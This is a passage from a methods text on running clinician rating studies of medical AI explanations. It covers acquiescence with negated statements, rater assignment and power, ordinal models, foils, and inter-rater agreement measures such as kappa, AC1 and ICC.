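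The word "not" can also change which claim a clinician thinks she is judging. She may agree with both "low sodium raises the patient's risk" and "low sodium does not raise the patient's risk" without contradicting herself, if she takes the first to be about death rates and the second to be about cause.

*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* also warns that negated questionnaire items are not the exact opposite of directly worded ones. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study that reworded negative items as positive ones with the same content. Agreement between the two versions ranged from 0.35 to 0.76, where 1 would mean identical scores.

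### Estimating acquiescence from two groups

Suppose a researcher gives the positive sodium statement to one group of raters and the negated statement to another. No rater sees both versions, so none can adjust one answer to match the other. On the five-point scale, the first group's mean rating is 4.0 and the second group's is 2.6.

To compare them, the researcher reverses the negated score by subtracting it from 6, which turns a 1 into a 5 and a 2 into a 4. The 2.6 becomes 3.4. Without acquiescence, the two figures should be equal. Acquiescence pushes up the ratings of both statements, so after the reversal it has raised one figure and lowered the other. The researcher therefore takes the midpoint of 4.0 and 3.4 as the clinicians' real support for the claim, which is 3.7, and half the gap as acquiescence, which is 0.3. These two values reproduce the original means:

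- Positive statement: support + acquiescence = 3.7 + 0.3 = 4.0
- Negated statement: (6 − support) + acquiescence = 2.3 + 0.3 = 2.6

With two equations and two unknowns, the method gives an answer for any pair of means, whether or not its assumptions hold. It assumes that the negated statement is an exact mirror image, that acquiescence is equally strong in both groups, and that acquiescence simply adds the same amount to every rating. (It also needs groups with similar beliefs, which is a matter of how many raters there are and how the researcher assigns them.)

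Suppose first that the negated statement is not a true opposite of the positive one. Every clinician believes that patients with low sodium die more often, and nobody is acquiescent. All of them rate the positive statement 4. Seven in ten rate the negated version 2, but the other three read it as a claim about cause and rate it 4. The means are again 4.0 and 2.6. The correction gives an acquiescence of 0.3, although the true value is zero, and lowers the support from 4.0 to 3.7.

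A negated version that isn't the true opposite of the positive one can also make the estimate of acquiescence too low. Suppose six of ten clinicians are certain that low sodium raises the risk, and rate the positive version 5 and the negated version 1. The other four think it depends, find both versions too sweeping, and rate each one 2. The means are 3.8 and 1.4, and the estimate of acquiescence is −0.4, which wrongly suggests that the clinicians tend to disagree.

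Unequal acquiescence is hard to rule out. If it adds 0.5 to the positive ratings and only 0.1 to the negated ones, the same means of 4.0 and 2.6 correspond to real support of 3.5. Random assignment should spread agreeable people evenly across the groups, but it doesn't correct for wording that itself changes how readily people agree. Elek and colleagues cite arguments for an effect in each direction. A reversed item may make people read more carefully, which would reduce acquiescence, but people also find negated statements harder to disagree with, which would look like more acquiescence.

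The assumption that acquiescence raises both ratings equally fails at the ends of the scale. Clinicians who are certain of the claim rate the positive statement 5, so acquiescence cannot raise that rating. If it adds 0.6 to the negated rating, the means are 5.0 and 1.6, and the method estimates support at 4.7 and acquiescence at 0.3, half its true size. The assumption also fails if only a few people acquiesce. If three clinicians in ten rate every statement 4 and the rest rate the two versions 4 and 2, the means are again 4.0 and 2.6. The method then estimates support at 3.7, although it is 4.0 among those who considered the question.

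The same two means are therefore consistent with real support of 3.5, 3.7 or 4.0. Clinicians lean towards accepting the claim in all three cases, so a researcher could reasonably report that they do. The 3.7 estimate is not precise enough to rank the sodium statement above another that scored 3.6.

The correction also applies only to the group. For an individual, mixing positive and negated statements may make the score less accurate, as van Sonderen and colleagues show with the example of a tired patient who agrees with everything. A cardiologist who accepts all ten claims in a questionnaire, but would mark 4 whatever the wording, gets a mean of 4 if all ten statements are positive, which is about right. If five of the statements are negated and their scores reversed, her mean is 3, which wrongly makes her look undecided.

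### How people misread reversed statements

People may agree with both a statement and its reverse for reasons other than acquiescence. Van Sonderen and colleagues distinguish acquiescence from inattention, as when someone overlooks the "not", and from confusion, as when someone reads the item carefully but still gets the answer backwards. If all the clinicians accept the sodium claim, but three in ten overlook the "not" and rate the negated statement 4 instead of 2, the means are again 4.0 and 2.6. The researcher would then record a reading error as acquiescence.

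Van Sonderen and colleagues tested whether reversed items are useful by analysing 700 inflammatory bowel disease patients' answers to a 20-item fatigue questionnaire. Ten items describe fatigue ("I feel tired") and ten describe fitness ("I am rested"), so the reversal uses opposites rather than negations. The researchers paired each fatigue item with the fitness item closest to it in content. If direction made no difference, answers within these pairs should match better than answers to two items that run in the same direction but ask about slightly different things. Instead, the correlations averaged 0.63 for the matched pairs and 0.65 for the same-direction pairs. For both kinds of pair, about 5% of answers conflicted by at least three points on the five-point scale.

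The researchers conclude that reversing items is counterproductive and that all the items in a questionnaire should be worded in the same direction. Their data show that the reversed items brought little benefit. The evidence that they did harm is weaker, because all the patients answered the same mixed questionnaire and there was no comparison group with one-directional items.

The answers to one pair of items, which the paper reports in full, also suggest that some of the conflicts were not mistakes. Thirty-one patients gave sharply conflicting answers to "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot". Nine of them agreed with both, as people who tend to agree with any statement would. The other 22 rejected both, which makes sense for someone with a moderate amount of energy.

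To find out why people make genuine errors, Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, varied the wording of items and recorded errors and response times. The results fit the idea that errors increase with the number of mental steps someone needs to compare an item with what they believe, and did not fit inattention or acquiescence. To answer "low sodium does not raise his risk", a cardiologist who thinks that it does has to recall her belief, see that it matches "raise", take account of the "not", and turn the match into "disagree". Clinical features often record an absence, which adds another step, as in "not having diabetes does not lower his risk".

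Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, used eye tracking to distinguish wrong answers caused by difficulty from those caused by inattention. People who answer wrongly after looking at an item for longer than usual probably found it difficult, while those who look no longer than usual probably didn't notice the problem. They conclude that difficulty may matter more than survey researchers have traditionally acknowledged. If that is right, asking clinicians to read carefully will not prevent all the errors.

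It is less clear whether "not" or an opposite word does more damage. Baumgartner's lecture slides, *Misresponse to Survey Questions*, report how closely answers to each of four items about being outgoing followed answers to the rest of the scale, after allowing for direction. The figures were 1.17 for "talkative", 0.75 for "not talkative", 0.36 for "quiet" and 0.45 for "not quiet". Using the opposite word lowered the figure by 0.55 on average (interval 0.15 to 0.97). Adding "not" lowered it by 0.17 (interval from a fall of 0.58 to a rise of 0.24). The opposite word did more harm in this example, perhaps because a person can be neither talkative nor quiet.

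This research gives conflicting advice on reversed items. Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, favour keeping them, with caution, because they help control acquiescence, interrupt automatic answering and cover a subject more fully. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommends using them sparingly and says that a simple "not" is more likely to cause confusion. Elek and colleagues add that removing reversed items may only hide the problem, since the positive items could also be distorted and there would be no way to detect it.

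Searches found no study that randomly assigned clinicians to positive or negated explanation statements. The research on misreading comes mostly from people answering questions about themselves, such as how tired or how talkative they are. Clinicians may misread negated statements less often because they read and write phrases like "no chest pain" every day. They may misread them more often if they fill in the questionnaire between patients and the statements concern a model they have never used. A researcher who splits a questionnaire this way should first ask a few clinicians to explain their answers aloud.

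Language models would be a poor substitute for those clinicians. Braun asked five models, released in 2024 and early 2025, questions about legal texts in both neutral and yes-or-no form. In English, the models chose the second option 31–203% more often when it was worded as "no" than when it was worded neutrally. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, although "no" then meant the opposite. Newer models may behave differently, but these would have misled anyone who used them to estimate acquiescence in people.

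### Choosing the wording

A neutral two-sided question avoids much of this trouble because it contains no claim to agree with. One of Braun's examples asks whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void" instead of asking whether it is valid. According to *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015), an often proposed remedy is to rewrite the answer options so that they address the subject directly, and the American National Election Study has adopted it. For the man with heart failure, the question could be: "Among patients admitted with heart failure, how does the risk of dying in hospital compare between those with low sodium and those with normal sodium?" The options would be "higher with low sodium", "about the same", "lower with low sodium", "it depends" (with space to say on what) and "I don't know".

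This wording separates beliefs that a plain "disagree" combines. It also states the comparison and makes clear that the question is about association, not cause. The researcher can then check whether the direction clinicians choose matches the sign of the SHAP value. This wording is best when the researcher wants to know what clinicians believe about a feature's direction.

Asking directly is not enough if the answer options cover only one direction. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019), experts judged how likely it was that each new test result meant a patient had got worse since the morning rounds, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The unusually careful instructions explained that the top score meant a clear signal, not a large increase in risk, and asked raters to avoid the middle of the scale. But a result that showed clear improvement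 and a result that showed nothing could both receive "extremely unlikely". This matters little for alerts about deterioration, which the study was designed for, but it would matter a great deal for an explanation that also lists features that lower the risk.

A neutral question about sodium does not show the rater the explanation, so it cannot replace a rating when the researcher wants a judgment of a written rationale. The researcher can still offer two-sided options, for example by asking whether the rationale gives sodium "too much weight", "about the right weight" or "too little weight". A rater who thinks sodium matters, but less than the rationale suggests, can then choose "too much weight".

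Negated statements are mainly useful when the researcher has to keep the agree-or-disagree format, perhaps to compare the results with an earlier study, and wants a rough idea of how much acquiescence has inflated agreement. They should be short, with one "not" and no feature that records an absence. An example is "His age does not raise his risk." Van Sonderen and colleagues suggest presenting ordinary and reversed items separately, which makes people less likely to miss the change of direction.

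An opposite statement instead tests whether clinicians notice the direction of an effect at all. If most clinicians in one group accept "low sodium raises his risk" and most in another reject "low sodium lowers his risk", they have at least distinguished a harmful direction from a protective one. The researcher should not subtract the second score from 6 and average the result with the first, because clinicians who think sodium has no effect will reject both statements.

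## Choosing raters and assigning them to groups

Once the statements are ready, the researcher has to choose the clinicians and decide which statements each one will rate. A difference between two average ratings may come from the explanations, the wording or the raters. How she recruits and assigns the raters determines which of these causes she can rule out.

### Who should rate

A panel of cardiologists is suitable if the researcher wants to know what experts believe about heart failure. If she wants to know what the model's users are willing to accept, and the model is meant for general wards, she needs ward nurses and junior doctors. Either way, she needs several raters because expert reasoning varies, as Brankovic and colleagues point out.

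The choice of raters limits what the results can show. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals compared explanations of a model that predicts health risks in pregnancy. In 30 of 42 responses, they preferred a combination of SHAP and fuzzy rules, which use graded categories such as "fairly high". Only three of the 14 worked in obstetrics and gynaecology, and all had less than five years' clinical experience. Senior obstetricians might have chosen differently, but the study included none.

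Clinicians' ratings can also differ by profession. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. After working through the survey's examples, the physicians rated explanations as more important than they had before, while the nurses' ratings did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses follow more standardized protocols, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do next. Another 23 people started the survey, which took 48 minutes on average, but did not finish it. If people who find explanations tiresome were more likely to give up, the ratings are too favourable.

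Raters also have to understand the format of the explanations. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) showed clinicians a video about reading SHAP bar charts, then gave them a ten-question form to check that they understood the task. Without such a check, a low rating could mean either that a clinician rejected the explanation or that she misread the chart.

### Who rates what

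*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) classifies experiments by whether each participant responds to every item and whether each participant responds under every condition. The table applies this classification with clinicians as the participants and explanation statements as the items.

| Design | Example with 20 clinicians | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
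|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates everything | All 20 rate the same ten statements | How statements differ and how clinicians differ | Clinicians' time limits the number of statements |
| Groups rate different statements | Ten clinicians rate statements 1–10 and ten rate 11–20 | The average rating over more statements | One set may score higher because its raters are more lenient |
| Groups rate different versions | Ten clinicians rate the positive versions and ten the negated ones | The effect of wording, with nobody seeing both versions | The groups may differ in more than the wording |
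| Crossover | Each group rates half the statements in one version and half in the other, and the groups swap halves | The effect of the version within each clinician | Seeing one version may affect later answers to the other |

The designs differ mainly in how lenient and strict raters affect the result. A clinician might habitually rate half a point too high. If she rates both versions, the extra half point cancels out when the researcher subtracts one of her averages from the other, but if she rates only one version, it stays in the result.

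Brown and colleagues had all 39 clinicians rate three types of explanation for each of five patients. Ratings of increased trust were 0.17 points higher for feature attributions than for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the prediction to change. The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary from one sample to another, was 0.06. The clinicians then gave each type one overall rating. The difference was 0.24, but its standard error was 0.13 and it was not statistically significant. The estimate from the same clinicians was therefore much more precise when they rated explanations for five patients than when they gave a single overall rating.

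Assigning raters to separate groups requires far more people than having every rater experience both conditions. In simulations of economic experiments, *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) found that separate groups needed four to eight times as many participants. The ratio for clinicians would depend on how much they differ in leniency.

It can still make sense for clinicians to rate different material. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) found that, for a fixed number of ratings, they could compare summary-writing programs more reliably when each rater had their own documents than when several people rated the same ones. A researcher comparing two explanation methods may likewise learn more from additional patients than from second opinions on the same patients. But if she wants to know whether one statement about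 sodium is plausible, she needs many clinicians to rate that statement.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used different versions of the same items, in which lay participants read an argument for an answer to a question, an argument against it, or both, and then rated how plausible the answer was. The researchers reused ratings from an earlier study for the condition without arguments, so comparing ratings with and without arguments mixes the effect of the arguments with any differences between the two sets of participants.

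### The Bayesian network crossover

Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, used a crossover design to test written explanations of a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities. This network predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot properly. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten patients. They first gave their own view of each patient and ranked the information behind it. They then saw the model's prediction, with an explanation for only half of the patients.

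The researchers divided the patients into two sets of similar complexity and the clinicians into two groups of similar expertise. One group saw explanations for the first set of patients, and the other saw them for the second. The researchers also randomised whether each clinician began with the explained or the unexplained predictions, so that practice and fatigue would not consistently favour one condition.

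Trust in the predictions did not differ detectably between the two conditions (p = 0.82). The researchers used only patients for whom the model was right, and the clinicians could often have reached the same conclusion without help, so an explanation had little chance to expose a mistake or resolve a disagreement. The analysis also compared two different clinicians on each patient, so differences in leniency added noise. The swap stopped these differences from favouring either condition overall, but comparing each clinician's own ratings with and without explanations would have removed more of the noise.

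The same study measured plausibility without agreement ratings, by comparing the factors each clinician had named beforehand with those in the explanation. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation contained at least half of the clinician's factors. Acquiescence cannot affect this figure because the clinicians gave their reasons before they saw the model's. But the measure did not penalise extra factors, so an explanation that listed every fact in the patient's record would have scored 100%.

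### What randomisation can do with 20 clinicians

Assigning clinicians at random prevents their characteristics, including ones the researcher has not thought of, from systematically influencing which version they get. If she instead gave the positive statements to the day shift and the negated ones to the night shift, she could not separate the effect of the wording from any difference in seniority or tiredness between the shifts.

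Chance can still produce unequal groups, especially when the groups are small. If ten cardiologists and ten general physicians are split at random into two groups of ten, there is an 18% chance that one group gets at least seven of the cardiologists. If cardiologists rate the statements one point higher on average, a seven-to-three split creates a gap of 0.4 points between the groups even when the wording has no effect. With 100 of each specialty, a split that uneven would practically never happen.

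The researcher can prevent this problem by randomising the cardiologists and the general physicians separately, so that each group gets five of each. She can also balance experience by pairing clinicians with similar careers and tossing a coin within each pair. Neither method balances characteristics she did not record, such as how much someone likes computers.

Even perfectly balanced specialties leave a lot of random variation. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, ratings on a five-point scale typically had a standard deviation of about 1. If each clinician contributes one rating and there are ten per group, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

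√(1²/10 + 1²/10) = 0.45.

A difference has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. For a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes 2.80 × 0.45, or about 1.25 points. (The exact figure is nearer 1.3, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from few people.)

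| Clinicians per group | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.25 points |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.89 points |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.56 points |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.40 points |

In the earlier reversal example, the two groups' means differed by 0.6 after reversal, which gave an acquiescence of 0.3. With ten clinicians per group, the 95% interval for that acquiescence would run from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the researcher could not tell strong acquiescence from none. The researcher would need about 44 clinicians per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6 gap.

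Asking each clinician more questions helps only up to a point. Suppose half the variance in the ratings comes from stable differences in how readily clinicians agree, and half from variation among each clinician's own answers. If each clinician rates ten statements, the detectable difference falls from 1.25 points to 0.93. With a thousand statements it would still be 0.89, because if a group of ten clinicians happens to agree more readily than most, asking them more questions doesn't change that.

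Larger studies with separate groups have the same problem. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* divided 68 clinicians among three descriptions of AI systems. The researchers calculated that the study had 80% power only for comparatively large effects, roughly one standard deviation between the highest and lowest groups. It found a difference in how explainable the systems seemed but none in trustworthiness or responsibility. It could easily have missed moderate differences in those two.

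### Matched pairs in Pavia

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) matched raters in pairs and gave each pair different cases. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, assessed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted or could go home. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each pair had one clinician from each specialty, with similar experience, and reviewed ten patients, so the study covered 50 patients with two opinions on each.

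For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order: a Bayesian network, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree produced by a method called AraucanaXAI. They rated on a six-point scale whether each was easy to understand and whether it helped them make a proper decision. They then said whether they agreed with the prediction and which explanation suited the case best.

The pairing makes the comparison of specialties fairer because the raters in each pair saw the same patients and had similar experience. But each patient had only one rater from each specialty, so the pairing does not show whether a disagreement comes from specialty or personality, and two emergency physicians might have disagreed just as much.

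Infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their answers, and emergency physicians preferred it in 44% of theirs. One emergency physician, who thought aloud while answering, liked the decision trees because they resembled the flowcharts that emergency physicians use. This makes it plausible that the specialties really differ. But each percentage comes from only five people, so one clinician who chose the same method every time would account for 20 percentage points.

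The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the difference between specialties in how understandable they found the Bayesian network. A rank test that compares five people with five others cannot give a p-value below 0.008, however much their ratings differ, so the researchers must have treated each person's repeated ratings as independent. Steen and Markert simulated this kind of mistake with equally good summarisation programs. When the same three people rated all 100 documents, standard tests found a difference between programs in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters, they still found one in about 8%.

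The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen patients so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. The researchers see a risk that clinicians rely too heavily on the model. However, they counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and they suggest that many of these patients were borderline, so a clinician could reasonably disagree with the original decision.

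The order of the cases makes the figure harder to interpret. Every clinician saw five correct predictions and then five wrong ones, because the researchers did not want early mistakes to put clinicians off the explanations. By the sixth patient, clinicians may have learned to trust the model or become tired. The researchers also did not ask clinicians for their own decisions before showing them the explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations persuaded them or they would have made the same choices anyway.

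Agreement with the predictions increased with years of experience, though a pattern among ten people could easily be accidental. If it holds more widely, recruiting senior clinicians would not guarantee more critical ratings. The three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed least, at 70–80%.

### Mixing positive and negated statements

A researcher who wants to use both wordings of ten statements can give one group the positive versions and the other group the negated versions. She can also mix them, so that group A gets statements 1–5 in the positive form and 6–10 in the negated form, and group B gets the reverse. Either way, each statement appears in both wordings, and no clinician sees both versions of the same statement.

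Giving each clinician a mix of positive and negated statements is better because her ratings of one kind can then be compared with her ratings of the other. Suppose a clinician adds half a point to every rating. If all her statements are positive, she appears to support the model's claims by half a point more than she does. If five are positive and five are negated, the extra half point raises her apparent support on the positive statements and lowers it on the negated ones, so it cancels out of her average.

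The gain in precision can be large. Suppose again that half the variance comes from how readily people agree and half from variation between answers. With 20 clinicians and ten statements, the standard error of the average support is 0.17 with one wording per group and 0.05 with mixed questionnaires. The researcher would need 220 clinicians to reach the same precision with one wording per group. In practice the advantage is smaller because clinicians also differ in how far they believe the model's claims, and mixing doesn't reduce that variation.

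Mixing also exposes clinicians who answer without reading, because marking 4 for every statement produces contradictory answers. These clinicians get a neutral score, which may misrepresent their beliefs but suits a study of the statements, since their answers contain no information about the statements.

The researcher can still keep the two wordings in separate blocks, as van Sonderen and colleagues suggest. Half of each group should then start with the positive block, so that the effect of wording is not confused with the effect of fatigue.

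### A model for the ratings

Averages treat the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". They also hide acquiescence among people who are already at the top of the scale. An ordinal model avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the answers. Steen and Markert used one for their seven-point ratings, with terms for the summarisation program, the document and the rater. For explanation statements in two wordings, a suitable version is

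logit P(Y ≤ c) = τ_c − (w × s + a).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Y is the rating that one clinician gives to one statement, from 1 to 5.
- c is a point on the scale from 1 to 4, and P(Y ≤ c) is the probability that the rating is c or lower. (There is no equation for 5, since every rating is 5 or lower.)
- logit converts a probability p into log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value from very negative to very positive.
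- τ_c is the threshold between ratings of c and c + 1. The four thresholds need not be evenly spaced.
- w is the wording, +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one.
- s is the statement's support, which is how strongly clinicians in general accept the underlying claim. It is positive if they accept it and negative if they reject it.
- a is the clinician's tendency to agree, which pushes her ratings up whatever the wording. The model assumes that these tendencies follow a normal distribution across clinicians.

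Because s is multiplied by w, higher support raises ratings of the positive version and lowers ratings of the negated one, while a higher a raises both. If the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the sodium claim has a support of 1.5, a clinician with a = 0 has a 62% chance of rating the positive version 4 or 5, and the same chance of rating the negated version 1 or 2. For a clinician with a = 0.5, the chance of rating the positive version 4 or 5 rises to 73%, and the chance of rating the negated version 1 or 2 falls to 50%.

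The data cannot determine both the thresholds and the average of a, because adding 0.3 to every threshold and to every clinician's tendency leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the researcher sets the average of a to zero, the model shows which clinicians agree more readily than others, but not whether clinicians as a whole are acquiescent. To estimate the average, she can instead require the thresholds to be symmetrical around zero, as in the example. That estimate depends on the assumption that the negated statements are exact mirror images of the positive ones. If clinicians interpret "does not raise his risk" as a claim about cause, the model will count some of their agreement as acquiescence, just as the reversal calculation does.

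The basic model also assumes that all clinicians share the same view of each claim, apart from random variation. Steen and Markert let raters differ in which program they preferred as well as in how generous they were. Here, that means replacing s with s + b, where b is how much more or less a clinician supports the model's claims in general. Mixed questionnaires let the researcher separate b from a, because b changes sign with the wording and a does not. If a clinician sees only positive statements, a and b always appear as a sum and no analysis can separate them.

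Brown and colleagues used a simpler model that treats the answers as numbers from −2 to +2 and includes a term for each participant's baseline. This model is easier to explain and often leads to similar conclusions when ratings are spread across the scale. Brankovic and colleagues recommend analysing such answers as categories, which matters most when many answers are at one end of the scale.

### Blinding and order

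Blinding means hiding information that could bias a rating. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), two primary care physicians reviewed 70 explanations from a model that detects cognitive impairment in speech, without knowing the model's prediction, the true diagnosis or each other's ratings. All 70 explanations came from cases the model had classified correctly, so even with blinding, the ratings don't show how the physicians would have judged explanations of its mistakes.

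Reusing practice cases in the study itself can also influence ratings. The three physicians who rated intensive-care explanations for Yu and colleagues first did a calibration exercise to agree on what the criteria meant. Two of the practice examples reappeared among the 50 cases, and any guidance the physicians had received on those two could have made their ratings more alike.

Blinding does not prevent order effects. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, clinicians listed the features they thought most important and could revise the list after each explanation. They made fewer changes after later explanations. The researchers had randomised the order for every case, so this did not favour one type of explanation. If the order had been fixed, the first explanation would have looked the most influential.

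Randomising the order works well on average, but with few raters one explanation may still come first too often. *Argus* (2020), which describes a tool for planning experiments, explains the alternatives. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, so using each equally often requires the number of participants to be a multiple of 24. A Latin square uses four orders, arranged so that each condition appears once in every position, and requires a multiple of four. Hou and Wang randomised the order of their four explanation methods for 32 clinicians. With that number, they could have used a Latin square, but not all 24 orders equally often.

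### Foils

A foil is a deliberately wrong, random or reversed explanation that the researcher mixes in with the genuine ones. An average rating of 4.2 for genuine explanations means very little if the foils average 3.9, but if the foils average 1.8, the clinicians have at least distinguished the two. Each clinician rates both kinds, so her readiness to agree largely cancels out when the two averages are compared.

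Each type of foil tests a different aspect of clinicians' judgment. For the man with heart failure, reversing the sodium line to "low sodium lowers his risk" tests whether clinicians notice the direction of an effect. Replacing sodium with a randomly chosen feature tests whether they care which features appear. Pairing his case with another patient's explanation, with the values changed to match his record, tests whether they judge the explanation against his case or just find it generally sensible.

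Foils should match the genuine explanations in length, vocabulary and layout, or clinicians may spot them from their style. Someone with medical knowledge also has to check that the foils are wrong. A feature chosen at random might be a recognised risk factor, in which case a clinician who accepts it has made no mistake. For the same reason, a researcher needs more than one or two foils. If one of two foils is medically defensible, recruiting more clinicians will not fix the test.

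In the Pavia study, SHAP and the decision trees explained what the model had done even when its prediction was wrong, so the wrong predictions were not foils in this sense. A clinician could find such an explanation clear and still reject the prediction. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which ones. Researchers who use foils can give raters a similar warning. This is fairer to the raters and encourages them to read carefully, but it may also make them suspicious of genuine explanations.

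The intensive-care validation by Yu and colleagues came closer to using foils because it deliberately included "Poor" and "Boilerplate" explanations. Although the selected cases missed their target scores, the physicians' ratings followed the intended levels fairly well. The physicians gave the "Boilerplate" group a mean usefulness rating of 1.07, about as low as "Poor" and far below "Excellent". The overall mean implies that the two middle groups averaged about 2.5.

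These physicians were willing to give low ratings. Their average ratings were below the midpoint of 3 on six of seven qualities, and 3.13 on the seventh, conciseness. But the text had visible faults and the physicians could see the outcomes, which gave them help that raters of well-made foils would not have.

The main result was a correlation of −0.15 between the computed score and the physicians' ratings of usefulness, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.14. Fifty cases gave the study 80% power to detect a moderate correlation of 0.40. Yu and colleagues conclude that the study cannot show how the score would perform on correct explanations, because the ones it used were faulty. They plan to correct the software and have the new explanations checked clinically before repeating the ratings.

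## Measuring agreement and computing a score

Researchers usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely the clinicians' ratings match each other, and a score that summarizes the ratings for each statement or for the explanation as a whole. Both depend heavily on the formula used. In the first example below, the same answers from two cardiologists give an agreement of 90%, −0.05 or 0.89.

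### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

Percentage agreement is the share of statements that two raters answer the same way. With more than two raters, the researcher calculates it for every pair and averages the results. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two clinicians who each answer true-or-false statements by tossing a coin will agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

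κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater accepted statements at their usual rate but picked which ones at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Fleiss' kappa covers larger panels by calculating P_e from all the raters' pooled answers.

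Suppose two cardiologists each accept or reject 100 statements. Here are two possible results, both with 90% agreement.

| | Most statements accepted | Half accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 0 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the first result, each cardiologist accepts 95 statements. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. In the second, each accepts 50, so the expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The cardiologists agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is much lower in the first because one answer is far more common. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

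The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids this drop. It has the same form as kappa but estimates luck differently. For two possible answers,

AC1 = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of statements that the raters accept. In the first result, π is 0.95, so P_e is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. The reasoning is that raters agree by luck only when they are guessing, and that people who guess would spread their answers more evenly. That is doubtful for explanation ratings, because an acquiescent clinician who has not thought about the statements might well accept 95% of them.

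In the first result, each cardiologist rejected five statements, with no overlap. This tells us very little, because random picks would overlap by only 0.25 statements on average. Kappa is near zero because the answers contain no evidence that the cardiologists recognise the same bad statements. AC1 is high because they usually gave the same answer. Two careful experts who each mistakenly rejected five of 100 true statements could produce this table, and so could two people who ticked "accept" without reading and each hit the wrong box five times. Readers can't distinguish these cases using either coefficient. If the researcher publishes the four counts, readers can at least calculate both coefficients and see how many rejections the raters shared.

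### Ordered scales and larger panels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, so on a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 count as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving larger differences more weight. It equals 1 minus the observed weighted disagreement divided by the weighted disagreement expected by chance. A four-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference with linear weights, and 16 times as much with quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change the result noticeably, so the researcher has to state it. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

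Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the statements. It works with any number of raters, with categories or ordered scales, and with missing answers, so it is convenient when clinicians skip statements or rate different subsets. It doesn't solve the prevalence problem. For the first result in the table, alpha is also −0.05.

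The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats ratings as numbers and divides their variance into three parts. V_s is the variance between statements, V_r is the variance between lenient and strict raters, and V_e is everything else, such as a clinician's particular view of one statement. For a single rater,

ICC = V_s / (V_s + V_r + V_e).

For the average of k raters, the differences between raters partly cancel out:

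ICC = V_s / (V_s + (V_r + V_e) / k).

These versions measure absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and leaves out V_r, so its value does not fall when a clinician always rates one point lower than her colleagues.

| | V_s | V_r | V_e | ICC, single rater | ICC, average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar statements | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Varied statements | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

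The clinicians differ from each other equally in both rows, so the single-rater ICC is five times higher in the second only because the statements differ more. Within each row, the averaged ICC is much higher than the single-rater ICC. The averaged ICC is the right figure if the researcher will use the panel's mean rating, since it estimates how well another panel of 15 would reproduce the differences between statements. It is a poor guide to whether two individual clinicians would agree.

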